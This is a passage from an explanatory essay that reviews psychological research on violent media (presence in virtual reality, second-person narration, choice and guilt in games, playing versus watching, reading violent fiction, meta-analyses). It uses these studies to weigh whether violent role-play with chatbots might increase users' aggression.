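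| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Wanted to stop early | 12 | 1 |
| Heart rate while resting beforehand (beats per minute) | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Heart rate at the start of the test | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Heart rate at the end of the test | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| Median pause when she first stopped answering near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Median pause at the next and last question | 13 seconds | 8 seconds |

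The text group started with a higher heart rate, so the change is more informative than the level. By the end, the average had risen by almost 8 beats per minute among people who could see and hear the woman, and by only 1 in the text group. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat and is a sign of arousal. Around the time of the shocks, it was higher among people who could see and hear her, mainly at the later shocks.

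Under the rules, silence counted as a wrong answer, so participants were supposed to shock the woman when she stopped responding. Those who could see her waited much longer than those who could not, in one case for 78 seconds, and eight of them read the question out again. One kept calling "Hello?" to her. Two people admitted that they had stressed the correct answers earlier to help her. Slater and colleagues argue that this distinguishes the experience from a film, where viewers may shout at the screen but don't expect it to change anything. Like Gerrig's readers, the participants wished for a different outcome, but they could also act on the wish.

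The woman in the text condition was both invisible and uncomplaining, so the difference between the two groups doesn't establish that victims in text don't upset people. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what would have happened if she had protested in writing. That untested condition is the closest to violent role-play, where Orrin asks "you" to stop in typed words. Separating the two causes would require testing a visible victim who never protests and a text victim who does. The researchers tried the first of these on three people in a pilot, and one participant thought he saw signs of discomfort that nobody had programmed, so people may need very little to imagine that a victim is suffering.

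The experiment was also small, and the researchers describe the assignment to groups as arbitrary, so the groups may have differed from the start. Five of the 12 people in the visible group who wanted to stop knew Milgram's work well, although this knowledge had no statistically significant effect. The researchers left out one person who stopped after five shocks, which makes the visible group look slightly more willing to continue than it was.

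A bigger difference from chatbots is that the participants were following instructions in a task they found unpleasant, whereas someone who role-plays a beating usually wants to. Even so, participants hesitated longer and felt worse when they could see and hear the woman, which complicates the idea that a more lifelike victim makes violence more tempting. A supporter of the rehearsal hypothesis could reply that 17 of the 23 still gave every shock, and so practised overcoming their reluctance. The experiment can't settle this, because it didn't measure how participants treated anyone afterwards.

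### Does more presence mean more aggression?

Some studies link presence in video games with aggression. Ruiz-Fernández, Junco-Guerrero and Cantón-Cortés (2021), in *Exploring the Mediating Effect of Psychological Engagement*, summarize two by the communication researchers Farrar, Krcmar and Nowak. In one, players who were more involved in a game were more hostile and more inclined towards physical aggression. In the other, players who felt more presence were more verbally aggressive and chose more physical aggression in hypothetical situations. Players who considered the game violent but felt no presence didn't show this tendency.

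These results fit the idea that violence has to feel real to have an effect. But researchers can't randomly assign players to feel present, only to conditions that encourage it. Players who are already irritable may get more caught up in a fight, which would make presence a sign of hostility rather than its cause. Players who saw the game as more violent also reported more presence, so the effects of perceived violence and presence are hard to separate.

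Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues surveyed 628 Spanish players aged 13 to 19 about their games, how engaged they became, and how often they had yelled at, threatened or hit their parents. After accounting for sex, alcohol and drug use, and violence seen on television, they found that teenagers who played more violent games reported less violence against their parents, while those who became more deeply engaged reported more. Greater violence was linked to flow (feeling at one with the game and losing track of time) and, for violence against fathers, also to absorption (total engagement), but not to presence itself.

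The questionnaire suggests a fairly ordinary explanation, because one item measuring flow was "if someone speaks to me, I do not hear him". Teenagers who don't hear their parents while playing probably argue with them more, whatever the game contains. The same could be true of violent role-play with a chatbot, where a correlation between absorption in the chat and fights at home might be caused by the hours spent chatting rather than the violence.

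Virtual-reality headsets offer a better test because researchers can decide who uses one. If presence greatly increased aggression, violent games in virtual reality should have much larger effects than the same kind of game on a flat screen. Bowman and colleagues report that the few studies of violent virtual-reality games have found effects about as small as those of ordinary games. These studies make a large increase unlikely, though there are too few of them to rule out a modest one.

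Even a clear effect of headsets would be difficult to apply to chatbots, because a headset adds place illusion, which typed role-play can't produce. Role-play might share absorption or plausibility with these games, but a general measure of involvement doesn't show which of them matters.

### Chatbots as make-believe

People may respond emotionally to a chatbot without believing that it has a mind. In *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026), the philosopher Tom Roberts of the University of Exeter argues that users often make-believe that a chatbot has thoughts and experiences, as they do with characters in novels. He considers these fictions distinctive because they are interactive and mix the real world with an imaginary one, and because users help to create them and appear in them.

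Roberts makes a philosophical argument and does not survey users, although Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* presents it as a study that explains why chatbots are so popular. Roberts uses it to explain why people confide in chatbots and grow fond of them, yet have few qualms about wiping their memory or switching them off. The argument is that they know "little is at stake, morally speaking".

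If Roberts is right, violent role-play can involve two layers of make-believe. The user pretends that Orrin is a carter with a broken nose, and may also pretend that the chatbot playing Orrin understands and enjoys the story. A user could then feel no guilt about killing Orrin but feel guilty if the chatbot seemed upset outside the story. Researchers who ask whether users feel guilt would need to know whether the guilt is about the character or the chatbot.

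The claim about few qualms doesn't hold for at least some users. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, which a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that it wasn't real. Another described a character as dead after a software update changed its personality. These posts show that knowing a character is fictional doesn't reliably prevent guilt, and the people who waited before shocking a virtual woman probably felt something similar. The posts don't refute Roberts's main idea, since people also grieve for characters in novels.

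### Confusing chats with real memories

In the same study, one user posted that they sometimes remembered an event and had trouble deciding whether it had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that some chats may enter autobiographical memory alongside experiences with other people. One paraphrased account is weak support for this, and they don't give a count of similar cases. The user's age was only inferred, and nothing in the account concerns violence.

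People also lose track of where ordinary stories came from, as Green and Brock's students did when they forgot whether the murder was labelled as fact or fiction. The Reddit user's mistake was more personal and could have worse consequences, because they were unsure whether something had happened to them, not to a stranger.

If such confusion is common, it may affect scenes that resemble everyday life more than the most violent ones. Hardly anyone would remember beating up a carter in a tavern as a real event. A bitter argument with a chatbot playing an ex-boyfriend would be easier to mistake for a real one, because a real argument with him might also have taken place by text message.

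## Being addressed as "you" and choosing the act

Arguing with a chatbot that plays an ex-boyfriend differs from reading the same argument in a novel because the chatbot addresses the user as "you" and the user decides what to say. These two differences are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. A second-person novel addresses the reader as "you" but gives them nothing to decide, while a player controlling a named hero in a game makes decisions for a "he" or "she". Psychologists have tested the effect of the pronoun mostly on readers and the effect of making decisions mostly on game players.

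### What "you" does to a reader

To study how readers picture an action, researchers show them a short sentence and then a photograph, and time how quickly they confirm that the two match. One example, from *Pronouns and Visual Perspective-Taking*, is "You are peeling the cucumber." Some photographs show the action as the person peeling would see it, and others show that person from the outside. Readers who imagined doing the peeling themselves should be quicker to recognize the action when the photograph shows it through the peeler's eyes.

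Brunyé, Ditman and colleagues (2009), in *When You and I Share Perspectives*, found that "you" and "I" led readers to take the inside view, while "he" led them to take the outside view. In a second experiment, when brief context came before the sentence, readers still took the inside view with "you" but took the outside view with "I". OnFiction (2008), a blog about the psychology of fiction, suggests that context lets readers see the "I" as a person in the world. This may not happen with "you" because the reader already knows who "you" is.

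The pronoun also affects memory. Ditman, Brunyé and colleagues (2010), in *Simulating an enactment effect*, found that people remembered actions better after reading about them with "you" than with "he" or "I", both ten minutes and three days later, but didn't remember descriptive details any better. This matters for the rehearsal hypothesis because people have to remember a script before they can follow it. In *Grasping the Agent's Perspective*, a study in Italian and German, sentences with "you" also influenced how people planned and carried out movements, but sentences with "he" did not.

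The picture experiments measure differences of a fraction of a second. Sato, Sakai and colleagues (2012), in *Towards a Cognitive Science of Literary Style*, used the same method with stories written entirely about "she", and analysed the responses of 52 students. After stories that described the woman's thoughts and sensations, such as clay drying on her hands, students took an average of 1,392 milliseconds to confirm the inside view and 1,510 to confirm the outside view. After stories that described only what an observer could see, they confirmed the outside view 47 milliseconds faster, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment varied the style of narration and not the pronoun, but it gives a rough idea of how large such effects are. It also suggests that a novelist who describes Tam's sore knuckles and rising temper can get readers to picture the scene from his viewpoint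 without calling anyone "you".

Pronouns seem to matter less in longer texts. *Readers select a comprehension mode independent of pronoun* (Hartung, Hagoort and Willems, 2017) describes a 2016 study by Brunyé's group in which the effects of pronouns were less robust for "I" and in narratives, because readers varied. People who considered themselves empathetic readers were more likely to imagine an "I" story from the protagonist's perspective. In their own experiment, Hartung and her colleagues played two seven-minute stories, one using "I" and the other "she", to 52 people in a brain scanner. They found no difference in brain activity between the pronouns when the protagonist did something. Differences appeared only when they grouped people by whether they said they had imagined the stories through the protagonist's eyes, as an eyewitness, or both at once.

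In an earlier study, *Taking Perspective*, Hartung, Burke and colleagues (2016) gave 52 people Dutch short stories in "I" and "he" or "she" versions. Readers were more absorbed in the "I" versions but, judging by their skin conductance, seemed slightly more aroused by the "he" or "she" versions. The more absorbing version of a violent scene may therefore not be the more arousing one.

Neither study tested the pronoun "you". The researchers left it out because it is rare in literary fiction and people often take it to mean anyone, as in "you never know". A chatbot's "you" is hard to read that way when the chatbot has just reacted to the user's punch, so the effect could be stronger in role-play. But the picture experiments used everyday actions such as peeling vegetables and picking up a towel, and readers may be less willing to imagine themselves beating someone.

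Grammar also limits the comparison. Brunyé and colleagues found that readers pictured an act from the actor's perspective when "you" was the subject of the sentence. That condition covers "You hit Orrin" but not "Orrin hits you", the more common direction of violence among Character.AI's characters. A user might also type "I grab him by the collar" and then read "you tighten your grip". In the experiments, "I" belonged to a character somebody else had written, so they don't show how people picture an act they are describing in their own words.

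### Fictions about the person playing

Calling the reader "you" doesn't by itself make a story about the reader. In *Videogames as Self-Involving Interactive Fictions*, the philosophers Robson and Meskin (2016) use "self-involving interactive fictions" to mean fictions that are about the people who consume them because of how those people interact with them. They exclude Italo Calvino's second-person novel *If on a winter's night a traveler* because its readers interact with it only by reading. They think most video games with a story qualify because players change what happens.

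Robson and Meskin's main evidence is how people talk about games. If Bill is playing as Spider-Man and defeats the villain Galactus, his friend Sally can naturally tell him, "You beat Galactus." If Ben is watching *Doctor Who*, it would be very odd to tell him that he beat the Daleks. Sally would be wrong to say that she had beaten Galactus, because she only watched. Robson and Meskin conclude that Bill's actions make something true about Bill in the fiction. This applies only to his own playing of the game, since its makers have never heard of him. In *Still Self-Involved*, a reply to a critic, they describe a player who has her character attack a skeleton with a sword when she could have retreated. They argue that the player herself attacks it in the fiction.

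In this sense, someone who role-plays the tavern fight can say "I hit Orrin", but someone who reads the chat on Reddit afterwards can't, although the text uses "you" for both. A video game player presses a button and might later describe the result as "I shot him", whereas a chatbot user performs the act by writing the description itself, "I punch him".

Writing "I" doesn't necessarily make the story about the user, though, just as a novelist can write "I killed him" in a murderer's voice without the story being about the novelist. Robson and Meskin say that people playing a racing game picture themselves as racers, "not as detached co-authors of a story about racing". A chatbot user can be both, imagining being Tam while typing the punch and then becoming an author again when rewriting Orrin's reply. Šekrst, in *The Status of Video Games as Self-Involving Interactive Fictions*, treats self-involvement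 as a matter of degree, which suits role-play better than a yes-or-no classification.

In *Me and My Avatar*, Carlson and Taylor (2019) agree that these games are about their players but deny that players usually imagine being their characters. In *Spec Ops: The Line*, the player's character, Captain Walker, becomes delusional and furious with the refugees he came to save. Carlson and Taylor argue that players are more likely to find his anger disturbing than to share it. They also discuss Aaron Suduiko's example of a player who keeps a character away from a corner because the player, unlike the character, knows a monster is there. A chatbot user who has deleted a reply in which Orrin wins also knows something Tam doesn't.

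Carlson and Taylor propose that the character acts as the player's proxy, roughly as one person can act on behalf of another. The disagreement matters for violent role-play because a user who shares Tam's rage may be practising anger as well as violence, and Lin's experiments on games suggest that this kind of identification can lead to aggression. If the user instead treats Tam as a proxy, they could be responsible for the punch without sharing the rage, and could feel guilty while Tam feels triumphant.

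### Who decides what in the tavern fight

In the six-turn version of the fight, the user and the model each decide different things:

| Turn | The user's decision | The model's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user catches Orrin cheating and grabs him | That Orrin cheated and that Tam gets physical | None |
| 2. Orrin smirks as the room watches | Whether to keep the reply | That Orrin shows no remorse and has an audience |
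| 3. The user punches Orrin | To throw the first punch | None |
| 4. Orrin is on the floor, asking "you" to stop | Whether to keep the reply | That the punch lands and that Orrin surrenders |
| 5. The user doesn't stop | To continue after the surrender | None |
| 6. Two more blows land and the room goes silent | Whether to keep the reply | How many blows there are and how the room reacts |

The user makes the two decisions that matter most morally, to start hitting Orrin and to carry on after he surrenders. But the model wrote the surrender that makes carrying on so cruel. If Orrin had picked up a stool instead, the same words from the user at turn 5 could have described self-defence.

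The user and the model share responsibility for the violence in turn 6, whereas a punch button doesn't divide responsibility this way. The user decided that Tam keeps hitting Orrin, but the model decided on two blows, when it could have written one or ten. Carlson and Taylor explain a player's control by pointing out that Walker would not have taken cover if the player hadn't pressed the button. Similarly, Tam probably wouldn't have hit Orrin again if the user had typed that he stepped back. But the user's words determine the act less closely than a button does, because the model could have responded to "I don't stop" by having the innkeeper drag Tam away.

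This is another reason counts of violent messages don't show who chose the violence. A count like the one in the screenshot study would attribute the last two blows to the chatbot because they appear in its message. But the user asked for more violence, without describing it, and then kept the reply. Keeping a reply is usually a weaker decision than typing one, since it can mean doing nothing. However, a user who regenerates a reply until Orrin begs has chosen the begging almost as clearly as a user who writes it.

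### Guilt after choosing violence

People who choose an act may feel more responsible for it than people who read about it. Green and Jenkins (2014), in *Interactive Narratives*, discuss this possible effect of stories that let readers choose where the plot goes, often at a few decision points. They also discuss effects on absorption, identification and attitudes, but much about the psychology of these stories was unknown in 2014.

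Experiments show that players can feel guilty about violence in games even when they know that nobody is hurt. In *Just a Game?* (2010), Tilo Hartmann, Erhan Toz and Marvin Brandon compared players whose violence was justified in the story with players whose violence wasn't. Unjustified violence made players feel guiltier, and more empathetic players felt more guilt. The reason for an act can therefore change how the player feels even when the actions on screen are much the same.

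In *Being Bad in a Video Game Can Make Us Morally Sensitive* (2014), Matthew Grizzard and colleagues tested whether such guilt has any use. They assigned some people to play as a terrorist and others as a United Nations soldier. Two other groups didn't play but recalled real events, which one group felt guilty about and the other didn't. Playing the terrorist produced more guilt than playing the soldier, and this guilt was associated with greater concern for the moral principles the player had violated. If pretending to do wrong simply made people care less about it, one would expect the opposite. But the study measured moral concerns shortly after play, not whether participants treated other people better.

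In both experiments, the researchers gave players their roles. In *Mirrored Morality* (2012), Andrew Weaver and Nicky Lewis let 75 participants choose for themselves as they played the opening act of the role-playing game *Fallout 3*. Most treated the game's characters as they might have treated real people. Those who behaved badly felt guiltier but didn't enjoy the game less, so guilt may not be enough to make someone stop.

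Someone assigned to play a terrorist in an experiment may feel guilty because they would never have chosen the role. People who seek out violent role-play with a chatbot are more likely not to mind the violence, or to enjoy feeling a little guilty. Experiments that assign roles may therefore overestimate how guilty typical users feel. Weaver and Lewis's participants could choose their actions, but they were playing for a study, and the game's makers had written the options. Guilt may also fade with repeated play, which a single session can't show.

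Guilt and aggression can occur together. Bowman and colleagues point out that some of the violent content researchers have linked to aggression has also led to guilt and spontaneous moral debate among players. A player could feel bad about hitting a character and still find it easier to imagine doing it again.

### Excuses for violence in play

People can avoid guilt by finding reasons why their usual moral standards don't apply. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement. It includes believing that the victim deserved it, that someone else was responsible or that no real harm was done. Games often supply such reasons: the enemy soldier shot first, the zombie is no longer a person, or it is only a game.

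Players of *Spec Ops: The Line* have another excuse because they cannot progress until Walker commits atrocities. Bowman and colleagues report that journalists complained that the game forced players to commit war crimes. Yet Carlson and Taylor consider the game notable for drawing players' attention to their own role in causing the violence. A player can accept that role and still blame the studio for offering no alternative.

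A chatbot user can't make the same complaint about the tavern fight, because Tam could walk out at any turn. If having no alternative usually protects players from guilt, they should feel more guilt in role-play they choose freely. Carrying on at turn 5 is a good test of this, since Orrin has already surrendered and nothing in the story requires another blow.

But the user can also write his own excuses. At turn 1, he decides that Orrin palmed a die, so the beating looks like punishment before it begins. If he feels uneasy when Orrin asks him to stop, he can type that Orrin is reaching for a knife. In the shooter experiment, the researchers provided the justification and the player could only accept or reject it, whereas the chatbot user can invent one whenever he needs it and change the scene to fit it. He can also tell himself that the chatbot was responsible for the last two blows, since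 they appeared in its reply.

A user who tells himself "it's only a story" might not feel the guilt that would otherwise make him hesitate, and so might practise violence without discomfort. Or the thought might keep the whole episode separate from real life, so that neither the guilt nor the practice would have much effect outside the chat.

The excuse "He deserved it" seems more likely to carry over into real life, because people also use it in real quarrels. A user who repeatedly has Tam explain why Orrin deserved it is practising putting a justification into words, as he would in an argument with a partner. Nobody seems to have tested whether inventing such justifications for a character makes people more willing to use them for themselves.

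### Testing the pronoun and the decision separately

An experiment could separate the effects of being addressed as "you" and choosing the act by having some people play the tavern fight with a chatbot and others read their saved chats. Half of the players would play Tam as "you", and the other half would control him as "he". Each reader would get one player's chat, with the pronoun unchanged. The chats would have to include deleted replies for players and readers to see exactly the same text. Comparing "you" with "he" would show the effect of the pronoun, and comparing players with readers would show the effect of playing, including making the decisions.

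Researchers would have to accept that some players will stop when Orrin surrenders. Telling everyone to continue would make the scenes more alike, but it would remove the decision the experiment is meant to test and let players excuse their actions as following instructions. Giving each reader one player's chat would at least ensure that readers see the same mixture of mercy and brutality as the players.

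Aggression scores alone could also hide the effect of choosing. Suppose that practising the attack raises aggression by *d* = 0.2, guilt about it lowers aggression by the same amount, and the two effects add together. The players would then be no more aggressive than the readers on average, and choosing would seem to make no difference, even though an empathetic user might come away less aggressive and a user with a ready excuse more aggressive.

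The researchers would therefore need to measure aggression, guilt and how easily the violent script comes to mind, and to record how players justified what Tam did. They should also repeat the measurements after several sessions, because the balance between guilt and practice could change if guilt fades faster than the practised script.

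## Playing compared with watching and reading

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to either act out a violent scene with a chatbot or read the same scene, and then measured their aggression. The closest evidence comes from a few video game studies that compared people who played a violent game with people who only watched one. Watching a screen isn't reading, however, so it also matters whether reading about violence makes people more aggressive, and even fewer experiments have tested that.

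### Playing and watching the same fight

In *Experimental Study of the Differential Effects of Playing Versus Watching Violent Video Games*, Polman, Orobio de Castro and van Aken (2008) tested children aged 10 to 13 at two Dutch schools. Most of the children left class in groups of three and drew numbers to decide their roles. One child played *Tekken 3*, a martial-arts game, for 15 minutes. Another sat behind a partition, watched the first child's fights on a television, and was told to follow that child's character closely. The third played *Crash Bandicoot 2*, a non-violent game, in a separate room. Each watcher saw the same fights as one player, much as each reader in the proposed tavern experiment would read one player's chat.

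The children later joined their classmates for free play. At the end of the day, they named anyone who had hit, kicked or pushed someone, fought, called people names, teased, gossiped, or frightened someone to get their way. They also said whether each act was a joke or deliberately hostile, and the researchers counted only the hostile acts. These acts are much closer to everyday aggression than blasting someone with noise in a laboratory.

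The analysis covered 56 children, half of them boys. The girls' behaviour didn't differ detectably between the three groups (*p* = 0.92). The boys' behaviour did, with a chi-square of 8.03 and *p* = 0.02. Chi-square grows as the groups' rankings move apart, and this *p* means that gaps so large would occur about 2% of the time if the games made no difference. Comparing the boys' groups two at a time gives a less tidy picture:

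| Boys compared | Chi-square | *p* |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 who played *Tekken* and 10 who watched it | 7.92 | 0.01 |
| 8 who played *Tekken* and 10 who played *Crash Bandicoot* | 2.01 | 0.16 |
| 10 who played *Crash Bandicoot* and 10 who watched *Tekken* | 2.11 | 0.15 |

Boys who played *Tekken* were more aggressive than boys who watched it, but not significantly more aggressive than boys who played the harmless game, *Crash Bandicoot*. The *Crash Bandicoot* players were also somewhat more aggressive than the boys who watched *Tekken*, though that difference could be due to chance. Playing any game for 15 minutes might make boys rowdier than watching one. Polman and colleagues acknowledge that a group that watched *Crash Bandicoot* would have helped to separate the effect of playing from the effect of violence.

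The small number of boys is a bigger problem. If scores follow a bell curve, a comparison of eight boys with ten becomes statistically significant only when the groups differ by about a full standard deviation, or *d* = 1. Effects in this field are usually between *d* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.4. An experiment this small will therefore miss most real effects and will probably overestimate any it does find. This is a reason to suspect that Polman and colleagues' estimate is too high, although they call it impressive that the effect was strong enough to detect with so few children.

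For the same reason, the result for girls is weak evidence that girls are unaffected. Polman and colleagues speculate that the boys, who played far more violent games at home, already had aggressive scripts for *Tekken* to activate. They analysed boys and girls separately, and an effect that is significant in boys but not in girls doesn't establish that they respond differently.

About a third of the children (32%) had worked out that the study was about violent games and aggression. They were spread evenly across the groups, and knowing the purpose didn't predict who behaved aggressively. However, it can affect the results of such studies. In two experiments with 788 and 1,182 participants, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024), in *The Game Within the Game*, told some people that the researchers wanted to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and others that they wanted to confirm that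 the games have no effect. Habitual players appeared less aggressive when they thought the researchers were trying to prove harm. Boys who liked *Tekken* might likewise have behaved better to protect its reputation, which would hide an effect. Chatbot users who resent filters and age limits would have a similar incentive.

The boys who went straight from the screen to the playground were more aggressive than those who had a gap of at least half an hour. This comparison combines players and watchers, so it suggests that any effect was brief but does not show how long the difference between playing and watching lasted.

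Two studies from 1987 and one from 2003 had found no difference in aggressive behaviour between playing violent games and watching violence. Polman and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses in the studies, such as comparing a game with a television programme that differed from it in excitement and frustration as well as interactivity. Their own study improved on this by showing both groups the same fights. But the evidence that playing leads to more aggressive behaviour than watching is still weak, because three studies found no difference and the contrary result rests on 18 boys.

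Comparing separate studies of games and television doesn't show whether playing is worse than watching, because the answer depends on which figures one picks. Polman and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.31 between violent television and antisocial behaviour, and 0.26 between violent games and aggression in the better studies, which makes television look slightly worse. Jih-Hsuan Lin's dissertation, *The Moderating Role of Media Interactivity* (2011), cites 0.30 for violent games and 0.17 for other violent media, which makes games look much worse. The studies behind these averages also differ in their participants and their measures of aggression.

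### Anger, arousal and identification

Lin ran two larger experiments on what people feel and think immediately after playing. In *Do video games exert stronger effects on aggression than film?* (2012), 102 male students either played a violent game, watched a recording of it, or watched comparable film scenes. Aggressive feelings, aggressive thoughts and bodily arousal increased more in the players than in either group of viewers.

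The second experiment, *Identification Matters*, included the comparison missing from the Dutch study. It divided 169 male students into four groups that played or watched either a violent or a non-violent game. Playing rather than watching increased aggressive feelings more when the game was violent. Players of the violent game also identified more strongly with their character than viewers did, and this identification was associated with greater aggressive feelings.

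In the first experiment, Lin found no sign that identification explained the difference between players and viewers, but in the second it did. According to Lin's dissertation, which appears to describe the second experiment, Lin wrote a new 15-item questionnaire that divided identification into four parts. The part that explained the players' greater aggressive feelings was "enactive experiences", but only after a statistical adjustment for another part, identification with outcomes. Although the more precise questionnaire may have detected something that the earlier measure missed, a result that depends on which part of a new questionnaire is used needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

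Even replicating the result wouldn't prove that identification causes the anger. Researchers can't assign people to feel identification, just as they can't assign them to feel presence, and players who were excited by the fight might have reported more identification and more anger.

Lin also found that, compared with students who watched the same game, those who played the violent game associated themselves more with aggressive concepts afterwards, and those who played the non-violent game associated themselves more with peaceful ones. If that carries over to role-play, taking part would strengthen the influence of whatever scene the user chose, including one in which Tam apologizes to Orrin. But the students' associations didn't explain the differences in their aggressive feelings.

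Lin's experiments are better evidence than the Dutch one that playing has a stronger immediate effect than watching, because they were larger and their results on feelings were consistent. However, they measured the students' feelings, thoughts and arousal, not how they treated anyone, and someone can be worked up after a fight and still behave normally. Playing also affected blood pressure in both kinds of game, so some of the arousal probably came from the effort of playing. That part of the effect should be weaker in chatbot role-play, where the user has no opponent to beat and can take ten minutes over a sentence.

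Typing Tam's words might make a user identify with him more than controlling a fighter with buttons does, but rewriting Orrin's replies might create some distance.

### Habitual players and habitual viewers

A laboratory session lasts minutes, but some people have played violent games for years. *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing* (Ubaradka and Khanganba, 2025) compared long-term players of violent games with long-term viewers of violent media at a university-level institution in India. The researchers recruited 27 people who had played mostly violent games for at least two hours a day over the past year, and 27 who had watched violent films, series or documentaries for at least as long and had played no games in that time.

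Participants saw faces on a screen and pressed a key when a face showed a particular emotion, such as anger, fear, sadness or happiness. The task didn't require them to harm anyone. People usually recognize happy faces most easily. The General Aggression Model implies that violent media could weaken this advantage by making hostile signals stand out more. The researchers expected players to do worse than viewers.

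Players actually recognized more of the target faces, 84% compared with 78% for viewers. They were also about 15 milliseconds faster and pressed the key by mistake slightly more often, but both differences could be due to chance. Happy faces were the easiest for both groups, at 93%. The groups' scores on a questionnaire about their own aggression didn't differ significantly, at 66 for players and 70 for viewers.

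Ubaradka and Khanganba suggest that fast action games train attention. A slow text conversation gives no such training, so chatbot users probably won't get the same benefit. The players and viewers also chose their own media, so people who are good at reading quick visual signals may be more likely to take up action games.

The study is weaker evidence that violent media leave emotional perception intact. It had no group that avoided violent media, so it could not show whether both groups had a smaller advantage for happy faces than other people. The violence was also often mild. The most popular game was *Valorant*, a team shooter in which players can turn off the blood, and its players rated its gore at 2.8 out of 7. Acting out abuse in a relationship for two hours a day is quite different from playing such a game.

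Recruiting separate groups was difficult because the audiences for different kinds of violent entertainment overlap. The researchers excluded 14 of the 52 gamers who volunteered for also watching too much violence. Heavy users of violent role-play probably also read violent fiction and play violent games, so a survey comparing role-players with readers would have the same problem.

### Reading about violence

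Experiments suggest that reading about violence may itself increase aggression, so only an increase beyond that would be extra harm from role-play.

In *Backbiting and bloodshed in books*, Coyne, Ridge and colleagues (2011) gave students a story about a quarrel between roommates. Pacific Standard's *Reading Fiction Impacts Aggressive Behavior* describes two versions. In the first, the quarrel ends in slapping, scratching and thrown objects. In the second, the wronged roommate secretly films the other breaking dorm rules and threatens to post the video online. This is relational aggression, which harms people through their relationships or social standing.

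While the students were reading, they received messages telling them to hurry up and stop wasting their partner's time. The partner was actually a computer program. In the first experiment, 67 students then played a game in which they could sound a loud buzzer at the partner. Those who had read about the physical fight sounded it louder and for longer. In the second, 90 students played a virtual ball-throwing game with the partner and a third player. This time, those who had read about the threat to post the video were more aggressive, throwing the ball to the partner less often.

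People who read about the physical fight retaliated more than the other readers in the first game but less in the second, which suggests that the story didn't simply make them angrier. It seems to have influenced which kind of retaliation came to mind, as one would expect if readers had picked up a script. The experiments don't show that either story increased aggression overall, because nobody read a story without aggression.

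The filmed roommate is probably the more relevant example for chatbot role-play, because a user could type almost the same threat. But the students only read about it, and no one has tested whether they would have retaliated more after writing it themselves.

In *When God Sanctions Killing*, Brad Bushman and colleagues varied the justification for the violence instead of its form. Students read a violent passage said to come from either the Bible or an ancient scroll. Half of them read a version in which God approved of the violence. All the students then competed against a supposed partner, and the winner could blast the loser with noise.

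At Brigham Young University, where 99% of the participants believed in God and the Bible, students were more aggressive if the passage came from the Bible or mentioned God's approval. At the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, where half believed in God and 27% in the Bible, God's approval also increased aggression, especially among believers. According to the researchers, quoted in The Psychologist, aggression increased even among participants who weren't devout.

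Every student read about violence, so this experiment can't show what reading violence does compared with reading something peaceful. But it shows that the reason a text gives for violence can affect how people behave afterwards. In role-play, a user who writes his own excuses could also have a respected character approve of the beating. The results for believers suggest that approval may have more effect if it comes from someone the user already trusts, although a tavern keeper in a story has much less authority than God has for a believer.

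*Is the Pen Mightier than the Sword?*, a thesis by Pigden (2021), partly fills the gap left by these studies with three experiments comparing reading violence with watching it. Pigden expected reading to have weaker effects. The first experiment found no effect of either. In the second, both reading and watching violence made people less helpful than a control group, but the readers also scored higher on social cognition, the understanding of other people's thoughts and feelings. In the third, reading violence increased aggression, and the size of the increase depended on how aggressive and empathetic people already were.

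These results don't establish that reading is safer than watching. They also suggest that a violent story can make someone both less helpful for a while and better at understanding others. A novel often gives the reader access to several people's thoughts, while role-play mostly keeps the user inside one character. If the improvement in understanding depends on those other viewpoints, role-play might make users less helpful without improving their understanding. Pigden didn't test this explanation.

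In *Read anything mean lately?*, Stockdale and Coyne surveyed 223 adolescents and found that those who read more aggression in books were more aggressive, even after statistical controls. In another survey, Pigden found that people with a stronger preference for reading fiction were less aggressive and more empathetic. Both findings can be true, because Pigden's concerns how much people like to read fiction rather than how much aggression their books contain. Neither establishes causation, since aggressive teenagers may choose more aggressive books.

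Novels don't always show the consequences of violence either. *A Mean Read* (Coyne, Callister and colleagues, 2011) examined 40 bestselling novels for adolescents and found that they presented most aggression without consequences. Verbal and relational aggression were more common than physical aggression. A novelist can plan the aftermath of a beating, but many apparently don't, so the missing aftermath in a chatbot scene may set it apart from *Crime and Punishment* more than from an average teen bestseller.

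The absence of pictures doesn't guarantee a weaker effect either. Lin cites studies in which better graphics and sound didn't change the link between violent games and aggression. Two large online experiments also found that making game characters behave more realistically didn't bring aggressive ideas to players' minds more readily. Those studies compared games with other games, but they weaken the case for dismissing role-play just because it is text.

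### How large the effects of violent games are

Hundreds of studies have compared violent games with non-violent ones or with no games, and psychologists still disagree about what they show. The 2003 review *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* claimed "unequivocal evidence" that violent media increase aggressive and violent behaviour. It estimated correlations of 0.13 to 0.32 even for severe violence.

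In 2010, Craig Anderson and colleagues published the most influential meta-analysis supporting this view. They found correlations of about 0.2 across experiments, one-off surveys and studies that followed people over time. Five years later, Christopher Ferguson pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents and got a much smaller figure. Two teams have since pooled studies that followed the same young people over time. Anna Prescott and colleagues (2018) concluded that violent games increase physical aggression, while Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Ferguson (2020) doubted that the games have any meaningful long-term effect.

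| Meta-analysis | Studies pooled | Size of the link with aggression |
|---|---|---:|
| Anderson and colleagues, 2010 | Experiments, one-off surveys and long-term studies | About 0.2 |
| Ferguson, 2015 | 101 studies of children and adolescents | 0.06 |
| Prescott and colleagues, 2018 | 24 long-term studies | 0.11, or 0.08 with more controls |
| Drummond and colleagues, 2020 | 28 long-term samples, about 21,000 young people | 0.06 |

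The last three figures differ much less than the conclusions researchers have drawn from them. They are not strictly comparable, because Prescott and colleagues estimated how well violent play predicts later aggression after accounting for earlier aggression, while Ferguson's figure includes surveys that measured people only once. Still, the best guess from these figures is that violent games account for less than 1% of the variation in aggression.

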